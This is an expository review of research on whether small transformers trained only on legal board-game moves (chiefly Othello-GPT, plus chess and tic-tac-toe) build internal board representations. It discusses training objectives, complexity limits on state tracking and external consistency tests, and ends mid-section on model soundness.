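# Whether training only on legal moves produces complex internal computation in game models

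## The question, the games and the models

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It learns to continue sequences of symbols, which need not be words. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained small transformers on written records of board games. The network receives a list of moves and outputs a probability for every move that might come next. Nobody shows it a board, tells it the rules or rewards it for winning. If the recorded players picked their moves at random from the legal ones, the best possible output gives every legal move the same probability and everything else zero.

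These models suit interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal numbers, because a researcher can compute the hidden state of the board exactly from any list of moves. The researcher can then search for that state, the contents of every square, inside the network. Nobody has a comparable reference for a model of English text. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They took their approach from Toshniwal and colleagues, who had worked with chess, and asked whether such a network just memorises correlations between moves or builds a world model, meaning an internal representation from which one can recover the state of the game and which the network uses for its predictions.

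### What the claim could mean

A July 2025 write-up of a one-layer tic-tac-toe transformer concludes that "even minimal training objectives can induce meaningful and complex computational structure", which is one of the broadest conclusions drawn from this line of work. A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to minimize or maximize. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) had already taken the Othello results as a hint that plain next-token training can produce "rich emergent structure", though he limited the point to a toy game.

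Others are more sceptical. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, analysed the same network. Their best guess was that it computes the board with many independent local rules, each tied to a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single succinct algorithm. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, raise a different concern, based on an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. That version predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, although both openings lead to the same board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba conclude that a model can name legal moves almost perfectly, and contain an almost perfect board that can be decoded from its internals, while probably still relying on memorised patterns in the sequences.

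A fair amount of this disagreement is about words, especially "minimal", which can mean several things. It could describe the loss function, the formula that scores each prediction, which is short. But the same formula trains the largest language models, so its shortness can't be what makes the result interesting. A more promising reading is that the training target is undemanding, because the model gets no credit for planning or good play. "Minimal" might also mean that the data contain little information. The data do leave out boards and rules, but there are a lot of them. Othello-GPT's main training set has 20 million games of up to 60 moves, or something over a billion moves in total. Random play is also unusually informative about legality, since it includes legal moves that no sensible player would make.

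"Complex" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the network represents a hidden state, that it composes many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, or that its mechanism takes a long time to describe. A mechanism can have some of these properties without the others. A short program that replays a game from the first move represents the whole board and composes up to 60 steps, but its description is brief. A table that pairs every possible list of moves with the legal replies would need an extremely long description, but it composes no steps. If Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT represents the board, but through a great many shallow rules that would take pages to write down. That would confirm the 2025 claim for a reader who cares about the hidden state, but not for one who hoped for an algorithm.

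The word "induce" makes the claim causal. Any structure found in a game model might be due more to the rules of the game, the amount of data or the size of the network than to the training objective. Separating these factors requires comparing models that differ in only one of them, so studying a single model is not enough.

### The rules, as far as legality needs them

Two people play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Black moves first. Cao and colleagues list three conditions for a legal move: the square must be empty, the new disc must flank at least one opposing disc, and it must be the player's turn. A new disc flanks opposing discs when it traps an unbroken straight line of them, in any of the eight directions, between itself and another disc of its own colour. The player then flips every trapped disc to that colour.

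In Li and colleagues' notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so C4 is just below B4. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, White's disc on D5 lies between C5 and Black's disc on E5, so it turns black. White replies at C6. D5 is now on the diagonal between C6 and White's disc on E4, so it turns white again. Black then plays D6, and D5 turns black because it lies between D6 and Black's disc on D4.

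| Move | Disc that flips | The trapping pair | Colour of D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | white |
| Black C5 | D5 | C5 and E5 | black |
| White C6 | D5 | C6 and E4 | white |
| Black D6 | D5 | D6 and D4 | black |

One disc has changed colour three times in three moves, although nobody ever played on its square. This makes Othello awkward for a sequence model. The list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, but the colours depend on the order of play and on discs that may be several squares away. Checking the flanking condition requires knowing the colours.

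According to Saint Louis University's *Othello Practice Range*, a player without a valid move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move, sometimes before the board is full.

Tic-tac-toe is far easier. The players alternate X and O on a 3×3 grid, and any empty square is legal until someone has three in a row. Which player holds which square affects legality only by determining whether the game is over. Chess is harder than either in some respects. Legality depends on the type of each piece, on what blocks its path, and on whether the move would leave one's own king under attack. Castling and en passant (a special pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opposing pawn's two-square advance) also depend on earlier moves, so knowing where every piece stands is not quite enough to determine which moves are legal.

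### From a list of moves to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues used 60, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. They numbered the squares row by row, so A4 is token 4, H6 is token 58, and the three moves above become 21, 22, 28. These numbers are only labels, so the model has to learn in training that C5 and C6 are neighbours, if that is useful. The sequence also omits colours, flips and passes. After a pass, the same colour moves twice in a row, as Cao and colleagues point out about their own collection of games, so one can't tell whose turn it is from whether the number of moves is odd or even.

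In next-token prediction, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary after each move, and training compares these probabilities with the move that came next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single move is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the recorded move. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Gradient descent then adjusts all the network's parameters slightly to lower the average loss.

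The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in Othello-GPT, and mixes in information about the token's place in the sequence. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers computed, unless something overwrites it. Researchers call the numbers computed during a run activations, to distinguish them from the parameters, which are fixed after training.

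A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector *q* from the current position and a key vector *k* from each position up to and including the current one. It then gives position *j* the weight

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1. Where a query and a key point in similar directions the weight is large, and the head copies over more of that position's content (after multiplying it by a further matrix). A head might, say, put its weight on every second move back from the present one, and in a game without passes it would then gather the moves of a single player. Later positions are off limits, since otherwise the network could simply copy the answer.

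The second part is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The units in the middle are called neurons. The nonlinearity lets a neuron respond to a conjunction, such as "this square is empty and the next one holds an opposing disc", which a linear map can't do. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

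### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues gave their network eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. They deliberately built in no knowledge of Othello and started the parameters from random values. Cao and colleagues, who work with a later port of the same model, report 2,048 neurons in each MLP and 25.3 million parameters in total. Each layer has four 512×512 matrices for its attention heads and two 512×2,048 matrices for its MLP, which comes to about 3.1 million parameters, two thirds of them in the MLP. The eight layers together have 25.2 million parameters, and the vocabulary and position vectors supply most of the rest.

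This is tiny for a language model but generous for Othello. The depth seems more limiting. Information moves through the network one layer at a time, so the model has to do all its computation about a 50-move game in eight rounds of attention and MLP. It isn't obvious how such a network could run the index-card program, which replays the game one move at a time.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the model, each on a different dataset. The synthetic dataset consists of 20 million random legal games, with almost 3.8 million more for validation. The championship dataset comes from two online collections of human tournament games, one with 7,605 games and one with 132,921. Li and colleagues combined the collections and set aside a fifth of the games for validation, which left about 112,000 for training. Unless otherwise noted, "Othello-GPT" means the version trained on synthetic data.

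### Why random games make legality the target

Suppose a position has *K* legal moves and the player picks one at random, each with probability 1/*K*. The earlier moves then give no help in predicting which legal move the player will pick. A network minimises its average loss by giving each legal move probability 1/*K*, which results in a loss of log *K*. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe the trained model's behaviour in these terms in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Such training has a legal-move objective, meaning that a network achieves the lowest possible loss by predicting the distribution over legal next moves, and favouring good moves does not lower the loss further.

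To do well on this target, a network has to find every legal move at each turn, whereas a human player needs to find only one. Black has four legal openings, so the best possible loss there is log 4, or about 1.39. A network that puts 0.7 of its probability on one of them and 0.1 on each of the other three has an average loss of about 1.82, even though it puts none on illegal squares. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the four legal openings and one illegal square has a lower loss of log 5, or about 1.61. Cross-entropy penalizes leaving out a legal move more heavily than putting a modest amount of probability on an illegal one.

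All this assumes that the random games came from random moves, and here the record is slightly untidy. Li and colleagues write that they produced the synthetic data by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree". The game tree contains every possible continuation from the opening, and a leaf is the end of one complete game. Taken literally, the phrase means that every complete game was equally likely, and that is a different distribution. If *N*(*m*) is the number of complete games that continue from move *m*, the best prediction for *m* becomes

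$$p(m) = \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')}.$$

If a position has two legal moves, one with a single possible continuation and the other with three, choosing between the moves uniformly at random gives each a probability of one half. Sampling uniformly from the leaves of the game tree instead gives them probabilities of one quarter and three quarters. A network trained to match the second distribution would have to estimate how many continuations follow each move as well as whether the move is legal, which is a demanding task.

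The literal reading, that the games were sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, is probably wrong. Nanda, who worked from the weights, dataset and code that Li's group released, writes that the games came from "choosing a legal next move uniformly at random". Cao and colleagues give the same account, and they also tested a related public collection of 990,623 games. They grouped the games by their first five moves and compared the sixth with a uniform choice among the legal moves. They found no departure from uniform at the 0.001 level in any group of at least 400 games. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has shown that the collection matches Li's training set. The collection also includes only games that run to the full 60 moves, which must slightly bias the last few choices. The description by Singh and colleagues also supports random move choice, because a model trained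 on uniformly sampled leaves would have learned uneven probabilities.

Sampling leaves uniformly would also be hard in practice, because it requires knowing, or estimating well, how many games lie beyond each branch of a tree that Li and colleagues call far too large to memorise. Playing random legal moves until the game stops is trivial by comparison, and it always ends at a leaf, though not at every leaf with equal probability. Most likely the phrase loosely describes that procedure, and 1/*K* for each legal move is the right ideal to compare the model against.

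Training on championship games keeps the same loss function but changes the objective. The best prediction is now the frequency with which tournament players choose each move in a given position. A legal blunder that no expert would make should get a probability close to zero, just like an illegal move, so the loss doesn't reward the network for distinguishing the two. The network can also lower its loss by predicting which legal moves a strong player prefers, so learning some strategy helps. Knowing which moves are legal still helps, because experts don't make illegal moves, but legality is only one part of the target.

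Differences between the two versions can't safely be credited to the objective alone, because the synthetic version also had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from. Li and colleagues found that its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version, and the extra games alone could account for much of that gap.

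## What predicting legal moves requires of any solver

The legal-move objective has the same form in every game, but the rules determine how much a solver has to work out to meet it. One can estimate a fair amount of this without training a model.

### One target in three games

Predicting legal moves in tic-tac-toe requires little computation. Until somebody wins, the legal squares are the ones missing from the move list, so a single attention head can gather all the information needed from the earlier tokens. Which player holds each square matters only after the fifth move, when a player can first have three in a row.

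Chess takes more work, and how much more depends partly on the notation. Standard notation names the piece, so "Bc4" means a bishop moved to c4. To find out what stands on c4, a solver can look for the last move to that square and check that the piece hasn't left since. Nanda considers the chess board far easier to follow than Othello's for similar reasons, since pieces never change colour and a model can locate a piece by looking up where it last went. Source-target notation writes the bishop's move as, say, "d3c4" without naming the piece, so the solver has to work out what was on d3, which may mean following the piece back through every move it has made.

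A solver that has located every piece must still consider several of them together to handle checks and pins. A pinned piece can't leave the line between an attacker and its own king.

In Othello, a solver cannot look up a disc's colour this way. Whether a move flipped a disc depends on the colours along the line at that moment, which depend on earlier flips, and so on back to the opening.

A comment under *large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum post about the original Othello paper, compares predicting legal moves to blindfold chess. The commenter had helped train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to play chess from move lists. The commenter argues that because such a model receives only moves, it has to rebuild the position from scratch for every prediction, and one slip can produce an illegal move even if the model has learned the rules perfectly. On this view,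 Othello-GPT's error rate of about 0.01% is a sign that it learned the rules very well. The commenter's group decided that chess models should get the position along with each move. As the post's author replied, that would have defeated the purpose of the Othello experiment.

"Blindfold" describes the input well but is a more doubtful description of the method. A human blindfold player keeps a position in mind and updates it after each move, and an eight-layer transformer has too few layers to do that for a whole game.

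### Boards that share their legal moves

Even in Othello, the legal moves at any one moment contain less information than the whole board. A strip of five cells shows why. M is my disc, Y is yours and an underscore is an empty cell. It is my move, and flanking works as in the full game.

| Strip | My legal moves | After I play cell 4 | Your legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| M M Y _ _ | 4 | M M M M _ | none |
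| Y M Y _ _ | 4 | Y M M M _ | 5 |

On both strips my only legal move is cell 4, which traps your disc in cell 3 against mine in cell 2. Cell 1 doesn't affect that move, but it determines whether you can reply. On the second strip you can play cell 5 and trap three of my discs against your disc in cell 1, while on the first you have no disc left to trap them against.

The legal-move partition puts two positions in the same group when they have the same set of legal next moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, define it formally under the name "next-token coarsening". If $\phi(x)$ is the state that a move list $x$ leads to, then

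$$q(x) = q(x') \iff \text{NextTokens}(\phi(x)) = \text{NextTokens}(\phi(x')).$$

The two strips share a group, so a model that represented only $q$ would predict my next move perfectly on either of them without knowing who holds cell 1. (Experiments by Vafa, Chang and colleagues suggest that trained models do lean towards this coarser grouping.)

A finer grouping compares all legal continuations. Let $L(x)$ be the set of continuations, of any length, that are legal after the move list $x$. Two move lists are Myhill-Nerode equivalent, a term taken from a theorem about formal languages, when $L(x) = L(x')$. The two strips are not equivalent because "4, 5" is a legal continuation of only one of them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the continuations that two states share their Myhill-Nerode interior. The boundary is the set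 of shortest continuations that only one of the states allows. For the strips, "4" is in the interior and "4, 5" is in the boundary.

In tic-tac-toe, a difference between two boards can take longer to affect which moves are legal. With the squares numbered 1 to 9 row by row from the top left, a game that opens X1, O5 leaves the same seven squares free as one that opens X5, O1. If play continues 2, 4, 3, X completes the top row in the first game and play stops. In the second game, X holds 2, 3 and 5, which don't form a line, so O can play 7. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal from one board but not the other is four moves long, so a solver can confuse the two boards for three moves without making a mistake.

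Even the full set of possible futures doesn't always determine the board. Two completed games of Othello can end with very different disc colours, but neither allows another move, so they are Myhill-Nerode equivalent. The same happens earlier in the game whenever two boards differ only in a disc that can no longer affect any legal move. Grouping by board is therefore the finest of the three groupings, grouping by futures is coarser, and grouping by legal next moves is the coarsest.

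*Large language models learn to represent the world* offers an argument that the set of legal moves is not much coarser than the board in practice, because in most positions the legal moves alone give a good idea of most of the board. If so, anything that can name the legal moves would contain enough information to partly rebuild the board, and finding a board inside Othello-GPT would add little to the fact that it plays legally.

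A rough count suggests that each colouring of the discs could have its own set of legal moves early in a game, but not late. After *t* moves there are *t* + 4 discs and 60 − *t* empty squares, and a solver can work out which squares are occupied from the move list. The discs could have up to 2<sup>*t*+4</sup> colourings, while there are at most 2<sup>60−*t*</sup> possible sets of legal moves. After 10 moves there are more than enough possible sets for each colouring to have its own. After 50 moves there are at most 1,024 sets for up to 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> colourings. Actual play can't reach all of those colourings, but excluding the unreachable ones wouldn't close so wide a gap. If a researcher can read nearly every disc's colour out of a network late in the game, the network must hold more information than the current set of legal moves.

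### What exact prediction forces

Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a model recovers the entire set of legal games if and only if its next-token prediction is exact, meaning that after every valid sequence it gives positive probability to all the legal tokens and to no others. This holds because a legal continuation is a series of legal single moves, so a model that is right about every move is also right about every continuation. The result suggests that a perfect predictor of the next move still needs the finer distinctions.

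A solver must predict the legal moves exactly for every move list, including those one move longer. Suppose two move lists allow the same legal moves now but different ones after the next move. A solver that always treated the two lists alike would be right now and wrong one move later. Exact prediction therefore requires a model to behave differently wherever two futures differ, but it doesn't determine when the model has to work out the difference.

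A recurrent network has to record who holds cell 1 immediately, because it reads one move at a time and keeps only a hidden state of fixed size. If that state doesn't include the owner, the network can't recover it later. A transformer can look back at the move list, so it can leave the owner undetermined at the position before my move and work it out from the earlier tokens at the next position. No single activation vector has to contain the whole board, or even the Myhill-Nerode class of the game so far.

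Training still puts some pressure on a network to represent more than the legal-move partition. Later positions use activations from earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier computation to lower the loss on later moves as well as on the current one. A disc's colour may be useful for predicting legal moves at position 21 even if it isn't needed at position 20. The task doesn't require the network to represent such extra information, though, and only examining a trained model's internals can show how much of it the model represents.

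The proof also doesn't cover a model whose predictions are very good but imperfect. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that continues until the grid is full. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a column is legal as long as it has room. A "model" that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the grid, yet with 1,000 rows its prediction is valid in more than 99% of states, because full columns are so rare. In a smaller example, they show two grids with the same legal moves and about 8.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> different 29-move sequences that are legal from both.

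In Othello, by contrast, a constant answer would do badly because the legal moves change at nearly every turn. But here too, a model may get almost every individual move right and still be wrong about many of the longer continuations that distinguish two boards.

### Sixty updates in eight layers

Replaying the game is the obvious way to find the legal moves, but it takes up to 60 successive updates, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. At each layer, the computation at a token position can use only what was computed there and at earlier positions by the end of the previous layer.

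Suppose the board after move 29 is complete at the end of layer 6. Position 30 can first read it in layer 7, so its own board is complete at the end of that layer at the earliest. Position 31 finishes in layer 8, which is the last layer, so position 32 can't finish. The network therefore can't compute every board by taking the finished board from the previous move and working out the flips. Whatever a position takes from earlier ones in the first few layers has to be unfinished in some way. It might be a provisional guess at some colours or the output of the kind of local rules that Lin and colleagues propose.

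Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, set out the alternatives for a simpler problem, in which a model reads a list of reshufflings of a few objects and must give their order after each one. In the sequential method, each layer completes one more step, so layer *l* holds the right answer for only *l* of the *T* positions in a list. At one update per layer, eight layers would cover 8 of Othello's 60 moves, or about 13%.

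The associative method is much faster. It uses the fact that reshufflings can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same: $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. The first layer combines neighbouring pairs, the second combines pairs of pairs, and after *l* layers each position holds the combined effect of the last 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. Six layers cover 64 steps, so by this count Othello-GPT has enough depth for a full game, with two layers left to turn the board into legal moves.

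The difficulty is in summarizing a sequence of moves. Any sequence of reshufflings of five objects is equivalent to one of 120 permutations, so its summary stays small. But the effect of an Othello move depends on the discs already on the board. A summary of moves 21 to 28 would have to specify what they do to every board where they are legal, and there is no obvious compact way to do that. The associative method shows that eight layers aren't necessarily too few, but it doesn't supply an algorithm for Othello.

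Li, Guo and Andreas found that some of the permutation models learned the associative method. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy to compute and rules out some of the final orders, and then used an associative procedure for the rest. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step replay, or of a method that handles the whole list in a constant number of layers. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, although an intermediate training task could steer models towards either. Models with the purely associative method tended to generalise better. Transformers can therefore learn to track a state by a method that nobody would use by hand, and can combine a shortcut with a systematic procedure. However, these models were trained to predict the correct state at every step, which teaches state tracking much more directly than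 a list of legal moves does.

### The complexity results, and how far they reach

A transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve these problems if their gates can count how many of their inputs are on. The class NC<sup>1</sup> contains TC<sup>0</sup> and allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no such transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC<sup>1</sup>, called NC<sup>1</sup>-complete, at every input length. These include tracking permutations of five objects.

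Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that tracking a chess game is another. In their version of the problem, the input is a starting board and a list of moves in source-target notation, and the output is the resulting board, or a null value if any move was illegal. Draws are ignored. The proof places a black rook on a8 and four black queens on b8 to e8, and gives a sequence of 12 moves that swaps the pieces on a8 and c8 while a white piece moves back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap other pairs. Because the notation doesn't name the pieces, the move list is the same whichever pieces are moving, so finding out whether the rook ends up on a8 amounts to composing all the permutations.

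The theorem is about boards, but the construction seems to carry over to legal moves. A queen on a8 can move diagonally to b7 and a rook can't, so a perfect list of Black's legal moves at the end would reveal which piece is there. The construction doesn't carry over to other notations, and Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make the problem easier.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes the levels below this hardest case, sorting problems by how a program updates its variables. At the easiest level, the program writes each variable once. At the second, it can overwrite a variable with a new value. At the third, it can update a variable from its old value, such as *x* = *x* + 5, and at the fourth, variables can swap contents. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, log-precision transformers can't get past the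 third level. The games fit these levels loosely. A tic-tac-toe square is written once, and a chess square in standard notation is overwritten. An Othello disc's new colour depends on its old colour and on the other discs in the line.

The theorems don't rule out a perfect Othello-GPT, because they concern inputs of unlimited length and an Othello game lasts at most 60 moves. Since the number of possible games is finite, a large enough network could store every answer, even at a small fixed depth. The theorems can't establish whether a solution fits in a network with 25 million parameters or whether training finds it, which are the questions that matter for Othello-GPT.

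Experiments are more informative here, but their results are mixed. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on three problems that each had 60 possible states, and recorded the fewest layers needed to exceed 90% accuracy. For the two problems in which the order of the steps matters, longer sequences needed more layers. One of those two is in TC<sup>0</sup>, so theory gave no reason to expect it to need more layers as sequences grew. Either transformers can't express a constant-depth solution to it or they have difficulty learning one. A simple recurrent network needed only one layer for all three problems.

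Chess itself turned out to be easier. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained a transformer and three recurrent designs on 10 million human games in source-target notation, the same notation as in the hardness proof. A prediction counted as correct only if all 64 squares, the side to move, the castling and en passant rights, and the move counters were right. With one or two layers, the transformer did much worse than the others. With four layers, all four designs got between 99.85% and 99.94% of human positions completely right, and with six layers between 99.95% and 99.99%. Accuracy was lower on random legal games of the same lengths, at 92.51% to 98.06% with four layers and 96.60% to 99.03% with six.

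The deeper models were also wider, so their better results can't be attributed to depth alone, and Walker and Lyons trained the models to predict the full position rather than the legal moves. Still, a six-layer transformer nearly solves the problem for games of ordinary length, though a fixed transformer probably can't solve it for games of unlimited length. The lower scores on random play suggest that some of this success depends on the habits of human players, which are absent from Othello-GPT's synthetic data.

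### What the loss pays for

Even if a network has room to represent the board, it will learn to do so only if training favours it. Nanda guesses that language models sometimes form explicit world models, but only when these lower the loss considerably and the model is big enough, because they use up parameters and space in the residual stream. Simpler methods are often enough. A chatbot, for instance, can play mostly legal chess without an explicit board. Nanda roughly estimates that Othello-GPT uses about 128 of its 512 residual-stream dimensions for the board, although the real number may be lower because features can share dimensions.

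In an Othello position with 30 empty squares, 10 of them legal, the lowest possible loss is ln 10 = 2.303 nats (the unit of cross-entropy under natural logarithms). A model that knew only which squares were empty would do best by spreading its probability evenly over all 30, for a loss of ln 30 = 3.401. Knowing the colours well enough to find the legal moves therefore reduces the loss in this position by about 1.1 nats, or nearly a third. In tic-tac-toe, knowing who owns which square doesn't reduce the loss at all for the first five predictions. If Nanda is right about the resources a model needs to track such features, one should expect an Othello model to represent disc colours and wouldn't be surprised to find little trace of ownership in a tic-tac-toe model.

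This reasoning treats training as if it compared complete solutions and selected the most efficient one. Gradient descent only makes small changes that lower the current loss, so it can fail to produce a structure that would have been useful, or keep one that no longer is. The argument therefore supports a reasonable expectation for each game but doesn't guarantee the result.

Going from nearly perfect to perfect prediction lowers the loss very little. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on illegal moves and spreads the other 99% evenly over the 10 legal ones. Each legal move gets 0.099 and the loss is 2.313 nats, only 0.010 above the minimum. This gap is −ln 0.99 for any number of legal moves.

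A mistake of that size in one position out of 1,000 adds about 0.00001 nats to the average loss. A network could keep getting an unusual pattern of discs wrong through millions of games, because correcting the error would barely lower the loss.

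## Tests from the outside: legality, consistency and transfer

Researchers can look for these rare errors without opening the model, by giving it lists of moves and checking its answers against the rules.

### How often Othello-GPT is wrong

Li and colleagues checked whether the move the model gave the highest probability was legal at every position in their validation games, which it hadn't seen in training. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17% of the time for the championship version. These rates can't be due to chance, because an untrained network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time.

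To test whether the synthetic model had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another on 20 million games that never opened with C5. C5 is one of four possible openings, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. On sequences it could not have seen, the new model's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

That result counts against the explanation that the model memorised games, which was never very likely. By the tenth move there are more possible sequences than games in the training set, so even ordinary validation games soon become new to the model. The experiment is weaker evidence against subtler explanations. As Li and colleagues point out, boards from the missing branch can still appear in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board. For example, C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 end in identical positions, and only the first order was missing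 from the data. A large collection of local rules, learned from the other three openings, would also carry over to games that begin with C5.

Checking only the top choice is lenient, too. A model that put all its probability on one legal move would get a perfect score, even if nine other moves were legal. Cao and colleagues instead added up the probability that Othello-GPT gave to all illegal moves and averaged it over 1,000 games. The average stays low for most of the game but grows with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58, when only two or three squares are empty.

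The two figures are compatible if most of the misplaced probability sits below the top choice. If the 7.1% came instead from games in which the model put all its probability on illegal moves at move 58, its top choice would be illegal in 7.1% of games at that move. This alone would raise the average error rate over 58 predictions to about 0.12%, twelve times the rate that Li and colleagues measured. Spread evenly over games, the misplaced probability adds about 0.07 nats to the loss at move 58, or only about 0.001 nats per move when averaged over a whole game.

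### Asking a chess model about one piece

Researchers were checking models' moves against the rules before Othello-GPT. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on human chess games in source-target notation, with each square as one token. This notation lets them test where the model would move a particular piece. After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they give the model the token f1, as if White had begun to move the bishop on that square. The model then predicts the square the bishop moves to. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model doesn't treat the piece as a bishop, and g2 that it has failed to account for the pawn there.

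The test used 1,000 positions, each between 51 and 100 moves into a game, and left out pawns. For a piece with *R* legal destinations, the last column of the table gives the share of the model's top *R* answers that are legal.

| Training games | Top answer legal, piece that moved next | Top answer legal, another movable piece | Top *R* answers legal, piece that moved next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 61.1% |
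| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 85.6% |

The amount of data makes a large difference even when the loss function and network stay the same. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the last column to training on real games, in which people play sensible moves. They give the same explanation for the lower scores on pieces that the player did not move, which often had legal moves but no good ones.

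They also trained versions on games in which some moves named the piece. When such a model is given the letter N, its output should be the square of a knight that can move. After training on 200,000 games, the output was correct every time for the type of piece that moved next in the actual game, and 99.6% of the time for other types. But the piece names gave this model information about the board during training that Othello-GPT never had. With only 15,000 training games, adding the names raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%.

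These prompts are more informative than an overall error rate because each concerns a particular piece. They don't show when the model computed the answer, because it may have searched the earlier moves for the bishop only after receiving f1. Access to old moves does matter. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the last 50 tokens, the score of the model trained on 50,000 games fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

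### Two routes to one board

An error rate also depends on which positions come up in testing. Vafa, Chen and colleagues look for inconsistency directly by comparing a model's behaviour after two different move lists.

The compression test that Vafa, Chen and colleagues use takes two lists of moves that lead to the same board, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5. After either list, White can play only C4 or E6, and all the later possibilities are also the same. A model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both lists. A trained model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it counts as accepting a continuation only if it gives each move in it a probability above some threshold. They used 0.01 in their main experiment.

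The distinction test uses two lists, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that lead to different boards, and checks whether the model finds the continuations that tell them apart, such as "4, 5" for the five-cell strips. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂, and let *A*(*s*) be the set that the model accepts after *s*. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (A(s_1) \setminus A(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

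Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's own shortest differences that are true. On the compression test there are no true differences, so any difference in the model's answers is an error.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version did well on both tests, while the championship version did badly on both and usually failed to treat two openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. The researchers then let each model play out games while they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The synthetic version still produced nearly perfect games however many moves they replaced, but the championship version failed almost at once.

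Their main experiment, on taxi routes in Manhattan, shows that a model with a good legality score can still have serious flaws. They trained transformers on lists of turns and checked whether each predicted turn was possible at the current intersection. The probe column shows how often a small classifier could identify that intersection from the model's activations, and the last column shows the share of routes that stayed valid when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal one.

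| Training routes | Legal top choice | Probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models look almost perfect in the first two columns. Training on random data helps a great deal, as it seems to in Othello, but even the random-walk model treated two routes to the same place differently about half the time.

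For Othello, these results show the difference between the two versions more clearly than they explain it. Random replacements produce games unlike any the championship model trained on. The synthetic model trained on random legal moves, so the same replacements produce ordinary games for it. The synthetic version also had far more training data.

Because of the threshold, the test also counts a legal blunder as rejected when a championship model rightly gives it very little probability. Low recall can therefore result from the model favoring good moves as well as from errors about the board. This explanation is weaker for poor compression scores, because both move lists lead to the same position. The two openings might still carry information about who is playing, though, and different players may prefer different replies. The history of a random game carries no such information, so the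 synthetic version's good compression score is easier to interpret.

The compression test still measures accuracy. A model that gets the legal moves right after every list of moves will pass whether it replays the game, combines hundreds of local rules or looks the answer up. Failing is more informative, because it shows that the model's answers depend on the moves that led to the board as well as on the board itself.

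### Playing against the model

Random pairs and random replacements may miss rare errors, so a more aggressive approach is to search for them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) calls a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every valid sequence that allows one. A single counterexample disproves soundness. The definition needs no probability threshold because it concerns only the move the model picks.

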